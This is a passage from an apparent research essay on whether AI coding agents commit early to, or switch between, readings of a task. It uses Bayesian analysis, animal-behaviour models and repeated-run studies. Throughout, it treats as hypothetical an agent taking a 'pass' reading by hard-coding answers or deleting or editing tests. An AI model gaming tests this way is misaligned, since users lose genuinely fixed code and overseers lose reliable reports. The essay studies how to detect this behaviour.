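After the first action, Bayes's rule gives $\pi_2=\pi_1P(G_1\mid C_1,r)/P(G_1\mid C_1)$. To find the probability of the first two actions together, we multiply the mixture for $G_2$ by $P(G_1\mid C_1)$, which cancels the denominator. The same cancellation occurs at every later step, so for $n$ actions

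$$\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(G_k\mid C_k)=\pi_1\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(G_k\mid C_k,r)+(1-\pi_1)\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(G_k\mid C_k,r')$$

The right side describes an agent that makes a weighted random choice between the readings before its first step and follows the chosen one to the end. A model that reweighs both readings at each step produces exactly the same distribution of runs. The simplest theory therefore predicts that an agent will commit to one reading early rather than alternate between them.

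The agent's commitment to one reading may not show until it takes an action that fits only that reading, which could be well into the run. The model also need not have chosen a reading internally. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) studies a guessing game in which a model must secretly choose an item and then answer questions about it. The paper defines "implicit inconsistency" as a shift from the chosen item to another while the answers remain consistent with one another. A model that follows the mixture could give consistent answers without having chosen an item at the start.

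Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, derived the equivalence for a single action and showed why it can cause problems. In their example, a model learns from an expert who always knows which of two boxes contains a prize. When the model picks a box at random, it treats the choice as the expert's and predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The correct update ignores the model's own action and uses only the observation that follows.

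They also simulated a choice among five slot machines, in which the expert tends to play the best machine. In one run, a model that counted its own choices as evidence played the third machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although that machine paid out only five times and the first machine was the best. Models that did not count their own choices as evidence kept trying different machines and mostly ended on the best one. The difference shrinks when observations reveal more about the hidden task. A coding agent's observations often reveal little about it, since an error message rarely shows whether the user would accept an edited test.

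An agent that ignored its own actions as evidence about how to read the task would not alternate in long blocks either. If two readings were equally likely and nothing else favoured one of them, the agent would pick one at random at each step. It would keep the same reading for two steps on average, and its record would look like noise.

The fourth assumption can be weaker. The environment's responses may favour one reading, provided that they occur with the probabilities the model predicts. For any next piece of text $x$, the new belief is $\pi_kP(x\mid C_k,r)/P(x\mid C_k)$, and $x$ occurs with probability $P(x\mid C_k)$. Averaging over all possible $x$ gives

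$$E[\pi_{k+1}\mid C_k]=\pi_k\sum_xP(x\mid C_k,r)=\pi_k$$

The model's belief in a reading is a martingale, which means that its expected next value, under the model's own probabilities, always equals its present value. The belief can still move a long way in a given run.

This limits how often a reading can recover after the model has nearly ruled it out. Suppose the model gives a reading a probability of 5%, and let $q$ be the chance that this ever rises to 95%. If we stop each run when it reaches 95%, the average belief must still be 5%. The runs that reached 95% contribute at least $0.95q$ to this average, so $q$ is at most 5/95, or about 5.3%. The same limit applies to a fall from 95% to 5%. The probability that a run that has settled on repair would switch to pass and then back is therefore at most $(1/19)^2$, or about 0.3%.

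Sampling at a low temperature usually strengthens a model's commitment to the reading it favours. If the model gives one of two readings a probability of 70%, and the readings call for different actions, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance that it follows the favoured reading to 84%.

In models of perception, adaptation weakens whichever interpretation is active. Here the active reading grows stronger, because every action that follows it adds evidence for it. An agent that alternates between readings must therefore violate at least one of the assumptions.

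### What could make the reading change

**Surprising observations.** The limit on reversals no longer holds if the environment produces evidence that the model considered improbable. Five observations that are each four times as probable under the other reading are enough to raise that reading's probability from 5% to 95%. Such evidence often justifies the change. It would cause alternation only if it repeatedly favored one reading and then the other.

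An agent's own behaviour could make it switch back and forth, if acting on each reading produces evidence against that reading. Suppose failed repairs make the pass reading more attractive, because people in the training text often take shortcuts after repeated failures. The agent then hard-codes the answers, a second set of tests exposes this, and the repair reading gains support again. Of the possible causes, this is the closest to adaptation, which also builds up only while an interpretation is active. Adaptation fades once the interpretation is suppressed, so to match it, old failures would have to lose influence as the run continues.

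**Loss of old context.** Compaction, which replaces a long context with a summary, may delete the actions that committed the agent to its reading. If the summary keeps only the original instruction and the state of the files, the model in effect chooses a reading at random again. With a 70% chance of choosing repair each time, the readings before and after the summary would differ 42% of the time. These changes would occur where the program shortened the context, which experiments on context removal can test. A summary that states the current reading would prevent them.

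In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found that models similarly depend on earlier text for consistency. They asked models for the probabilities of related future events and checked whether the answers contradicted one another. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, more than half of the cases contained a contradiction for almost every model and question type. When they asked them in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

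**Gradual forgetting.** A model may also give old evidence less weight while the text is still in its context. In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) showed models 100 rolls of a loaded die whose favoured face changed after the fiftieth. They compared the models' predictions with those of a Bayesian learner that raises its previous probabilities to the power $\delta$ before each update. With two options, this multiplies the old log odds by $\delta$. The best-fitting $\delta$ was below 1 for all six models tested, and lower in models trained to follow instructions.

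Forgetting, combined with self-generated evidence, could produce two attractors. Suppose an agent starts with even odds between two readings, then takes the action typical of its reading 80% of the time and the action typical of the other 20%. If it remembers everything, after 50 such steps it would take about 30 contrary actions in a row to bring the odds back to even. With $\delta=0.9$, the log odds level off near 8.3, and five contrary actions in a row would tip them the other way. The agent's later actions would then add support for the new reading. Such a switch resembles one caused by noise without adaptation, so the dwell times should be roughly exponential. Zhang and colleagues did find forgetting, but they measured it on dice and other random numbers, not on interpretations of a task.

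**Fading attention to the instruction.** The instruction is usually near the start of the context, and its influence may decline as the agent adds text. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, this would correspond to a change in $b$. If the instruction was the agent's main reason to favor the repair reading, the pass reading would become steadily more likely. This would be drift, or task insensitivity if nothing replaced the instruction as a guide. The agent would alternate between readings only if something restored the instruction's influence from time to time, such as a reminder from the user or the agent rereading the task.

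**Goals change in some training text.** Xie and colleagues assume one concept per document, but real documents include chat logs in which people change their minds and work records in which someone abandons a plan and later resumes it. A model trained on such text should assign some probability to occasional changes of goal. If that probability is 2% at each step, an exact Bayesian model would produce runs in which readings last 50 steps on average, as in its training text. The coin-toss argument still applies, but the initial draw now selects a schedule of changes.

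This cause is unusual because it needs neither faulty inference nor an unexpected observation. If the chance of change were constant, about 10% of readings would end within five steps. Very short durations are much rarer in perception, so recording how long each reading lasts could help distinguish this cause from one that resembles adaptation.

**Conflict between habit and reasoning.** Training may give a model a strong habit of getting tests to pass, while its written reasoning leads it to the repair reading. An agent that reasons only at some steps could then follow the repair reading at those steps and the habit at the rest.

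Two studies found that a model can contain a better estimate of a hidden fact than it expresses or uses. In *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), models inferred which of four types a film viewer belonged to and then predicted the viewer's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their predictions did not reliably improve to match. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares models' internal beliefs during games with the beliefs they state. In early rounds, the internal beliefs changed more in line with Bayes's rule than the stated ones did. Neither study tested whether this gap makes a model's actions alternate.

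### How far models depart from Bayes's rule

The case for early commitment also depends on how closely real models approximate an ideal Bayesian learner. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the martingale property by giving models a series of random outcomes, such as 50 coin tosses, having them continue the series, and checking whether the average outcome shifted along the way. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner. Over 100, departures were more frequent, and most models also failed a test with continuous numbers. The models tested were from the GPT-4 generation and earlier.

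Even a small chance of deviating at each step adds up over a long continuation. Falck and colleagues point out that if a model deviates with probability $p$ at each step, the chance of at least one deviation in $m$ steps is $1-(1-p)^m$. At 1% per step, 87% of 200-step runs would contain a deviation. But a single deviation would change the agent's reading only if later steps built on it.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models violate the exact rule, since reordering examples changes a model's predictions even when the order carries no information. They argue that the size of the error matters more than its existence. After 256 examples, two Qwen2.5 models came within 0.01 to 0.04 bits per prediction of the Bayesian answer. That error is very small for one prediction, but 0.02 bits at each of 200 steps would total 4 bits,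 enough that the 5.3% limit would no longer be guaranteed. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) studies the same process by tracking a model's predicted probabilities as it conditions on its own outputs.

Reasoning brings models much closer to the ideal. Filbry and colleagues invented families of proteins, told models the exact probability of each experimental result for each family, and asked for updated probabilities after every experiment. The answers soon diverged from Bayes's rule when models didn't reason, but recent models that did reason came close to the exact answer however many experiments they had seen. In a game of twenty questions, where the researchers checked the models against their own judgements, the best model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers. Agents usually reason before they act, so the ideal may describe them better than the older results suggest. But ten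 answers is far short of a long run, and *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* reports that belief updating gets worse over extended interactions.

Departures from Bayes's rule can also strengthen a model's commitment to a reading. Samanta and colleagues showed models 100 tosses of a biased coin and found that larger models often overreacted, making predictions closer to 0 or 1 than the evidence supported. An agent that overreacted to its own actions in this way would settle on a reading sooner than the ideal model.

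He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured the direction of the departures during written reasoning. A second model read each stage of the reasoning and scored the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted the change in belief, $\Delta b$, to the belief before it:

$$\Delta b=\beta_1 b_{\text{prior}}+\beta_0+\epsilon$$

Under Bayes's rule, $\beta_1$ should be zero. A positive value means that strong beliefs tend to grow stronger, while a process like adaptation would make the value negative by tending to weaken the dominant belief. The value was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject in which a single model reasoned step by step. Instructions to think critically did not remove the effect. The questions concerned forecasts, moral opinions and reviews of scientific papers, and the models received no new evidence while they reasoned.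 In that setting, the models typically erred by entrenching their current belief, which makes alternation less likely than Bayes's rule predicts.

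## How to tell switching from noise in a record of actions

He and colleagues measured entrenchment that would make alternation between readings rare, but we can tell whether it happens only from agents' actions. The order of those actions can distinguish an agent that alternates between readings in long stretches from one that picks a reading at random at every step.

### A worked example

Let A be an action that fits the repair reading and B one that fits the pass reading. Suppose one agent switches between two hidden states, repair and pass. It takes action A with probability 0.9 in the repair state and 0.1 in the pass state, and B otherwise. After each step, it stays in the same state with probability 0.95 and switches with probability 0.05. A second agent chooses between A and B by tossing a fair coin at each step. In the long run, both agents take action A 50% of the time.

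The switching agent leaves its state with probability 0.05 per step, so its mean dwell time is 1/0.05 = 20 steps. If we score each A as +1 and each B as −1, its average score is +0.8 in the repair state and −0.8 in the pass state. The correlation between two scores $k$ steps apart is

$$\rho_k = 0.8^2\,(2\times 0.95-1)^k = 0.64\times 0.9^k$$

This is 0.58 for neighbouring actions, 0.22 for actions ten steps apart and 0.08 for actions twenty steps apart. It is zero at every distance for the coin.

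Correlated actions also make whole runs differ more from one another. The variance of a run's mean score over $n$ steps is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)=\frac1n\left[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac kn\right)\rho_k\right]$$

Over 100 steps, the bracket equals 1 for the coin and about 11.4 for the switching agent, so the standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.34. A typical coin-tossing run therefore has between 45 and 55 A-type actions, and a typical switching run has between 33 and 67.

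We can add an agent that picks one of the two states before its first step and stays in it, and another whose probability of an A-type action falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 over the run. Both also average 50% A-type actions over many runs.

| Agent | Chance that the next action is of the same type | Correlation at 1 step | Correlation at 20 steps | Standard deviation of run means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
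| Coin toss | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Switching | 79% | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Early commitment | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Drift | 61% | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Early commitment and switching produce similar correlations between consecutive actions, but the correlation persists only under early commitment. Drift has a correlation similar to that of switching at 20 steps, but drifting runs resemble one another even more closely than coin-tossing runs do. A measure of variance across runs uses only the last column, so it can't distinguish these patterns on its own.

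Counting streaks of identical actions would badly underestimate the dwell time. The switching agent's streaks average 4.7 actions because stray actions interrupt them. Real records are also sparser than this example, since most steps fit either reading. If only every tenth step distinguishes the readings, a 100-step run yields ten useful actions, and neighbouring useful actions match 61% of the time instead of 50%. The expected gap would reach three standard errors after about 20 such runs.

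### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model handles stray actions by treating the state as unseen and inferring it from the whole sequence. It has a probability of moving between each pair of states and a rule for how each state produces actions. In the worked example, suppose a long series of A-type actions has raised the probability of the repair state to 99%. One B-type action lowers it to 65%. If another B follows, the probability drops to 16%, but if an A follows, it recovers to 94%. An analyst who has the complete record can also use later actions to decide whether an earlier B was a stray or the start of a new stretch.

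In studies of animals, each state usually has its own rule for responding to circumstances. If $x_t$ lists the circumstances at trial $t$, such as the stimulus and the previous choice, then in state $k$

$$P(\text{right}\mid x_t,\,z_t=k)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-x_t\cdot w_k)}$$

Here $z_t$ is the hidden state, and $w_k$ contains the weights on the circumstances in state $k$. The weight on the stimulus is large when an animal follows the stimulus, and the constant term is large when it always turns right. For a coding agent, $x_t$ could include the latest test results and error messages, so that an ordinary reaction to new output would not count as a change of state.

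Adding states to a model never worsens its best fit to the data used for fitting, so researchers judge a model by how well it predicts data they left out. They often express the gain over a simpler model in bits per choice. In the worked example, a model with the correct two states would beat the coin by between 0.25 and 0.42 bits per action. Even at 0.25 bits, a new 100-step record would typically be more than 30 million times as probable under the two-state model as under the coin.

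### Mice that alternate between strategies

Animals sometimes make mistakes on easy trials. Researchers call these mistakes lapses and have usually treated them as random noise from inattention or clumsy movement. If the animal were instead following another strategy for a while, its lapses would cluster in time. Researchers found such clusters in mice and people, who switched between a few strategies within a session and kept each for tens to hundreds of trials. The mice had one engaged strategy, which relied on the stimulus, and several biased ones, in which errors were frequent.

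Hulsey, Zumwalt and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements*, studied 13 mice that had learned to classify sounds or images by licking a left or right spout. One mouse began a session by licking left for 30 trials regardless of the stimulus. It then stopped responding for 14 trials, licked left again for 29, and then answered accurately for about 20 minutes. Neither a steady decline nor a single change of strategy could produce the return to licking left.

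The best hidden Markov model had three to five states, depending on the mouse. Every mouse had an accurate state and a disengaged state, and the other states were partial strategies such as a bias to one side. Across mice, the models correctly predicted 75.7% of choices, a 10.8% improvement over models with one unchanging strategy. Most changes were abrupt, with a median of 3.4 trials between leaving one clearly identified state and entering the next. About 13% of trials did not belong clearly to any state.

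Better prediction alone doesn't prove that the states are real, but Hulsey and colleagues also had independent evidence. They recorded pupil size, facial movement and running speed just before each stimulus, and did not use these measurements to fit the states. Mice were most likely to be in the accurate state when their pupils were of intermediate size. A classifier using only the bodily measurements distinguished the accurate state from the disengaged one 88% of the time. For an agent, the nearest counterpart would be evidence from its written reasoning or from a switching model fitted to its activations, provided the researcher had not already used that evidence to label the actions.

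Events outside an animal may cause it to switch states. Mohammadi, Ashwood and Pillow (2025), in *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making*, studied 37 mice that turned a wheel to show which side of a screen a pattern appeared on. After an opening period, the pattern appeared on one side 80% of the time for a block of 20 to 100 trials, then mostly on the other side, with no signal of the change. The researchers fitted models in which the chance of switching depended on recent events. They chose a model with four states, two engaged and two strongly biased, because its states were easier to interpret than those of a five-state model that predicted slightly better. The number of fitted states is therefore partly a matter of judgement and may differ from the number of strategies an animal has.

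The mice tended to use the left-biased state during left-biased blocks and the right-biased state during right-biased blocks. Past choices and stimuli predicted these switches. An observer who did not know about the blocks could easily mistake this sensible adaptation to a changing task for spontaneous alternation. Greater past reward, by contrast, predicted switches from engagement to disengagement, perhaps because the mice were no longer thirsty. If so, the water they earned while engaged eventually led them to disengage, much as adaptation ends a percept.

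### Lapses as exploration

An animal may also make apparent mistakes on purpose, to find out whether the less promising action is now rewarded. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, had 17 rats judge whether a series of clicks, flashes or both came faster than 12.5 per second. Over 347,537 trials, lapses occurred on 6% of trials with both clicks and flashes, 17% with flashes alone and 21% with clicks alone. A fixed rate of clumsy movements would have affected all three kinds of trial equally.

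Inattention might explain the difference if clicks and flashes together are harder to ignore. To test this, the researchers added trials in which the flashes came at 12 per second, too close to the boundary to help the rats choose. These trials were as noticeable as the others with both signals, so the rats should have lapsed equally often on both if inattention caused the lapses. They lapsed more often on the added trials, as expected if uncertainty encourages exploration.

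The exploration model uses the same kind of formula as a language model's decoder. If the correct action earns a reward $r$ and the other earns nothing, an animal that is sure of the stimulus chooses correctly with probability

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-r/\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is a temperature that rises with uncertainty about the value of the actions. The animal lapses 12% of the time when $r/\beta$ is 2 and about 5% when it is 3. When Pisupati and colleagues changed the size or probability of the reward for one action, only the lapses associated with that action changed, as the model predicts.

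Neither account explains all of the evidence. A long period of ignoring the stimulus can't explain the rats' results, because the trial types came in random order and lapses would have risen equally on all of them. Exploration at a steady temperature would scatter lapses throughout the session, so it can't explain why they cluster in mice. An animal could both explore within one strategy and switch between strategies. Likewise, a coding agent might hard-code an answer to see how it affects the test results, then delete it and continue the repair. That experiment would count as a stray action within the repair interpretation unless the agent built on it.

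### Abrupt steps and gradual ramps

Telling an abrupt change from a gradual one can be hard even with excellent data, as a long dispute about neurons in monkeys shows. The monkeys watched a cloud of moving dots and reported its main direction with an eye movement. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, which is involved in planning eye movements, fire faster or slower as the decision forms. Averaged over many trials, the firing rate climbs or falls gradually. Most researchers interpreted this as the gradual accumulation of evidence, but sudden jumps at different moments in different trials would give the same average. Averaging over an agent's runs can likewise make abrupt switches between interpretations look like gradual drift.

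In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) compared two models of a neuron's firing rate on single trials. In the ramping model, the rate follows a random walk with a steady trend until it reaches an upper limit. In the stepping model, the rate jumps once, at a random time, from an undecided level to a high or low one. The stepping model described 31 of the 40 neurons better, on a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. When they aligned trials to the estimated time of the jump, the average rate was flat before and after it. They noted that this flat average alone could not rule out ramping, because the jump times used for alignment came from the stepping model.

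In a comment on this study, Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) objected that the comparison was unfair because the stepping model allowed a jump at any time, while the ramping model had to start accumulating at a fixed time in every trial. The monkeys probably used only 70 to 310 milliseconds of evidence from trials that lasted 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, so a short ramp could start at various times and look like a step. In other experiments, where monkeys saw a sequence of shapes that each carried some evidence, the firing rate changed by several graded amounts within one trial.

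Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, found another flaw. In the ramping model, a falling firing rate continued towards zero, whereas real neurons levelled off at about 10 spikes per second. The researchers simulated neurons that ramped exactly as the model assumed, and the comparison correctly favoured ramping in all but one data set. They then added a constant 10 spikes per second to the same kind of data, so that neither model was correct. The comparison now strongly favoured stepping, although every simulated neuron still ramped.

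In *No cause for pause*, Latimer, Huk and Pillow then gave the ramping model a nonzero baseline and found that each model best described about half the neurons. They maintained that stepping still described many neurons well. Zoltowski et al. (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, found a similar split with more flexible models. For many neurons, however, the best ramp had such large random movements that it barely differed from a series of jumps. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* reports the same ambiguity in a different signal, with about half of single trials classified as ramps and half as steps. The researchers favoured ramps because of other evidence, including when the signal crossed various thresholds.

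Recording many neurons at once made single decisions easier to follow. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2023), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded up to 203 neurons simultaneously in the same brain area. The neurons' combined activity wandered gradually within each trial and spread out across trials as accumulated random evidence should, which supports ramping in the population as a whole. Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, estimated the energy landscape directly from neurons in a different area instead of choosing between preset models. The landscape sloped smoothly towards the correct choice, with one ridge on the way to the wrong one. Most neurons followed this landscape, but their firing patterns differed.

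A single decision can also involve both gradual accumulation and an abrupt change. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, recorded neural activity from rats that counted clicks on their left and right. At first the clicks drove the activity, which then rapidly changed course and followed its own dynamics. They estimated when this change happened in each trial and tested whether it marked the rat's commitment to a choice. Clicks affected the decision only if they came before the change. This result is stronger evidence than a good fit, because commitment would produce it and the estimate did not assume it. A researcher could test an agent similarly, by giving it the same hint before and after an apparent commitment and comparing the effects.

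### Markov models of agents' runs

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) built models of this general kind from records of an agent that tests computers for security weaknesses. The agent made 20 runs on each of 12 virtual machines, with at most 20 steps per run. A language model sorted each action and the computer's response into broad categories, such as looking up information and finding something useful. An algorithm then arranged the sequences of categories in a tree and merged branches that tended to continue in the same way. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them.

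In one task, the chain showed that after finding a weakness, the agent exploited it immediately in only 30% of cases. In the rest, it kept exploring although it already had the information it needed. Such patterns are hard to notice in individual records. But the states combine the agent's actions with the computer's responses, so a move from "searching" to "weakness found" may reflect the computer as much as the agent. An agent with one fixed goal would also pass through several states as its task progressed.

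To look for switches between interpretations, a researcher would need to model only the agent's choices and treat the computer's responses as inputs, as the mouse studies treat the stimulus. The runs would also need to be longer, because at the switching rate in the worked example, a 20-step run contains only about one switch on average and rarely enough evidence to show when it happened.

### Dwell times and returns

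After inferring which interpretation the agent followed at each step, a researcher can measure how long each one lasts. Long stretches are evidence against the agent choosing afresh at random at each step, and a shortage of very short ones suggests that something builds up before a switch. But the labelling method can create stretches. If an observer labels each step by the majority of the last ten actions, neighbouring labels share nine of those actions, so even random choices seem to form stretches. A language model that labels steps in order may also be biased towards repeating its previous label. It is safer to label the actions separately and out of order, and then use the statistical model to find the stretches. The end of a run also cuts its last stretch short, so a simple average underestimates how long stretches last.

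Task phases can produce real stretches of similar actions even when the agent's reading of the task doesn't change. A coding agent may read files for ten steps, write tests for fifteen and repair the program for thirty. If the observer counts all edits to tests as pass actions, the agent will seem to switch to the pass reading in the middle phase. Phases usually depend on progress through the task, so a researcher can check whether the apparent switches occur at the same milestones in every run.

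A return to an earlier reading is better evidence of switching than a single change, because steady drift and early commitment don't produce returns. In the worked example, about 96% of 100-step runs contain at least two changes of state, and hence a return. If states lasted 100 steps on average, only about 26% of runs would contain a return, so a lack of returns in short records is weak evidence against slow switching. A changing environment can also cause returns, as the alternating blocks did for the mice. For example, a coding agent that alternates between two sets of tests might change its behaviour each time because the error messages change.

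### Comparing models on new runs

Held-out prediction should compare switching with serious rivals. For an agent's record, these include at least:

- one reading with independent stray actions;
- a reading chosen at the start and kept;
- a gradual change in the probability of each action;
- a response to the latest observation, with no hidden state;
- a fixed order of phases, with no returns.

A two-state model can predict a drifting agent's actions better than a coin-flip model just because it is the only candidate that allows any change. The researcher should also hold out whole runs for testing, because neighbouring steps of one run share an error message or a half-finished edit, and a model can use that shared content to predict held-out steps without having learned anything about the agent's interpretations of the task.

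The dispute over neurons suggests testing the comparison on simulated records before trusting its ranking. A researcher can simulate records from each candidate explanation, add realistic complications such as task phases and bursts of related errors, and see whether the comparison still identifies the right explanation. Noise in a real agent need not be independent from step to step, since one failed command may take five steps to undo. If a small complication reverses the ranking, as the extra 10 spikes per second did, the ranking on real records is weak evidence.

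### Hysteresis

If two readings are attractors, the agent should tend to keep whichever it already has when the evidence is balanced. In the network model of perception, for example, suppose the inputs to populations A and B add up to 1 and the inhibition between them is 0.7. If A is active, B takes over only when its input exceeds 0.7. A then regains control only when B's input falls below 0.3. Between those values, whichever population is already active stays active.

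To test an agent for this, a researcher could strengthen the case for the pass reading in small stages and then weaken it again, noting where the behaviour changes in each direction. Adding notes to the context would give misleading results, because a model that merely adds up evidence would need five notes against a reading to cancel five in its favour, and so would switch back late even without attractors. Replacing one note with another in the same place avoids this problem, because the agent then sees the same instructions at each stage in both directions. Its earlier actions would still differ, but the test is meant to detect their influence. Changes to the environment can also make a reversal difficult. An agent that has deleted the tests may fail to resume the repair only because it can no longer run them, so the researcher would have to restore the files at each stage.

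### Resampling from one point in a run

A researcher can return an agent to the same moment a hundred times, which is impossible with a mouse. The researcher saves the context, the files and the state of the tools at one step, then runs the agent from there many times with fresh random draws. Every continuation starts from the same state because information passes between steps only through the context and the environment.

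In the worked example, suppose the saved point falls in the repair state. The chance of an A-type action $m$ steps later is

$$P(\text{A after } m \text{ steps})=0.5+0.4\times 0.9^m$$

This gives 86% after one step, 64% after ten and 55% after twenty. An agent that had committed to repair would stay at 90%, and a coin-tossing agent would be at 50% from the start. With 100 continuations, the standard error is at most five percentage points, so the test can separate these agents within about ten steps. A drifting agent would fall below 50% and keep falling. Saved points in the pass state help to confirm the result, because a switching agent should recover towards 50% from there, unlike a drifting agent.

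The researcher should read individual continuations as well as the average, because averaging can make abrupt changes look gradual. A continuation that moves from repair to pass and later returns to repair is better evidence of alternation than a gradual fall in the share of repair actions.

The same test can show when an agent commits to a reading. Continuations from a step before it commits should divide between the two readings, while continuations from a later step should nearly all follow one. This would detect the Bayesian agent described earlier, whose first revealing actions settle its reading for the rest of the run.

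Resampling just before an observed switch helps identify its cause. If switches happen by chance at the rate in the example, 5% of continuations will switch at the next step and about 40% will switch at least once within ten steps. If nearly all of them switch at the next step, the saved context or files probably contain the trigger, such as a new error message or the end of a task phase. The researcher must then judge whether that trigger justified a change of method or interpretation.

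Researchers should also choose the saved points in advance or at random. If they always start from an odd action, an agent with one reading and noisy behaviour will act normally again in most continuations, which can look like a return from another reading. The environment must also be the same in every continuation. A website that has changed since the original run, or a test that passes only some of the time, could send continuations in different directions even if the agent's reading never varied.

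## Evidence from repeated runs of the same task

Most studies of agents' consistency rerun the agent from the beginning, which is easier than resuming from a saved point partway through. They show how much repeated runs of a task differ, and sometimes the step where the runs diverge, but they rarely record how the agent interpreted the task in each run. Most of the models they tested date from 2024 to early 2026, so the success rates are out of date.

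### Success once and success every time

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran agents repeatedly on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks such as editing a slide or changing a system setting. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten.

The first figure is the agent's pass@10 and the second is its pass^10. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If the agent solves task $x$ in $c_x$ of $n$ runs, the estimate of pass^k over a set of tasks $X$ is

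$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\frac{\binom{c_x}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

A task that the agent solves in six of ten runs counts for 20/120, or 17%, towards pass^3 and for nothing towards pass^10.

The gap between the GPT-5 agent's pass@10 of 78% and its pass^10 of 36% partly reflects differences in difficulty between tasks. If every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, the first figure would imply a chance of 14% and the second a chance of 90%. The agent solved 36% of tasks every time, never solved about 22%, and had mixed results on the remaining 42%. Competing interpretations of a task could explain the mixed results, but so could a stray click or a window that loads slowly.

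Coding agents show a similar gap. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), their scores fall by a factor of two to three when they must succeed in all three runs rather than at least one.

### Removing the sources of variation

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested possible causes by removing them one at a time. To eliminate sampling noise, they set the temperature to zero and prevented other requests on the server from affecting the computation. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for the model OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model.

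The runs still differed. UI-TARS-1.5 succeeded in 29.0% of individual runs, but that figure would have been 20.5% if the three runs of each task had always ended alike. Small changes on the screen may cause some of the remaining variation. When the researchers changed the wallpaper, cursor size and other cosmetic details, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

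Deterministic decoding can't separate noise from early commitment, because it should make runs more alike in both cases.

In a second, more informative experiment, also at temperature zero, the model wrote one plan for each task and followed it in every run. A shared plan should usually keep the interpretation the same across runs, so it should greatly reduce the variation if competing interpretations cause most of it. One measure of the variation is pass^1 minus pass^3, the share of runs that succeed on tasks with mixed results. Between ordinary sampling and the shared-plan runs, it fell only from 10.7% to 9.4% for Qwen, from 10.1% to 7.4% for OpenCUA and from 10.1% to 9.5% for UI-TARS-1.5. Competing interpretations therefore seem to explain little of the variation in these three models, unless the plans left the ambiguity unresolved or the agents departed from them.

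The researchers tested clearer instructions on stronger models. They had GPT-5 compare each instruction with the evaluation script, the program that checks the result, and add whatever the script required but the instruction left out. In other trials, they let the agent retry a failed task up to five times. They either told the agent only that it had failed or also had a language model playing the user explain what was wrong. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in all three runs.

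| Model | Original instruction | Clarified instruction | Retries, told only of failure | Retries with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.454 | 0.576 | 0.557 | 0.632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.612 | 0.673 | 0.668 | 0.706 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 0.357 | 0.382 | 0.496 | 0.634 |

These gains overstate the effect of ambiguity, because the clarifications also gave the agents new information. One user asked for the addresses of five self-service machines, but the faulty script accepted only three entries. When the instruction was clarified to ask for three addresses, the agent went from succeeding in none of three runs to succeeding in all three. Another clarification gave the web address of a researcher's profile and told the agent which publication to choose, and the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. The agent had failed every time before each clarification, so the clarifications did not help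 it choose between a successful reading and a competing unsuccessful one.

Clarification reduced the share of runs that succeeded on tasks with mixed results from 12.2% to 10.5% for GPT-5 and from 9.0% to 5.8% for Claude, but raised it from 15.1% to 17.3% for Kimi. Much of the gain in reliability therefore came from higher overall success rather than closer agreement between runs.

Some tasks had two natural readings. "Make Times New Roman the default Font" could refer to the open document or to all future documents. A "note" on a slide could be a comment or a speaker's note. In both examples, the agent first chose the reading that the script rejected, then succeeded after feedback. The examples don't show whether the agent would have chosen different readings in different fresh runs.

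Runs still differed in their planning after clarification. The researchers compared successful and failed runs of each task and wrote a plan for later runs. After two rounds, the share of tasks solved every time rose from 57.6% to 65.1% for GPT-5 and from 38.2% to 42.4% for Kimi, but fell from 67.3% to 66.2% for Claude. The plans used information about which runs had succeeded, so they too did more than stabilise the agent's approach.

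### Where repeated runs diverge

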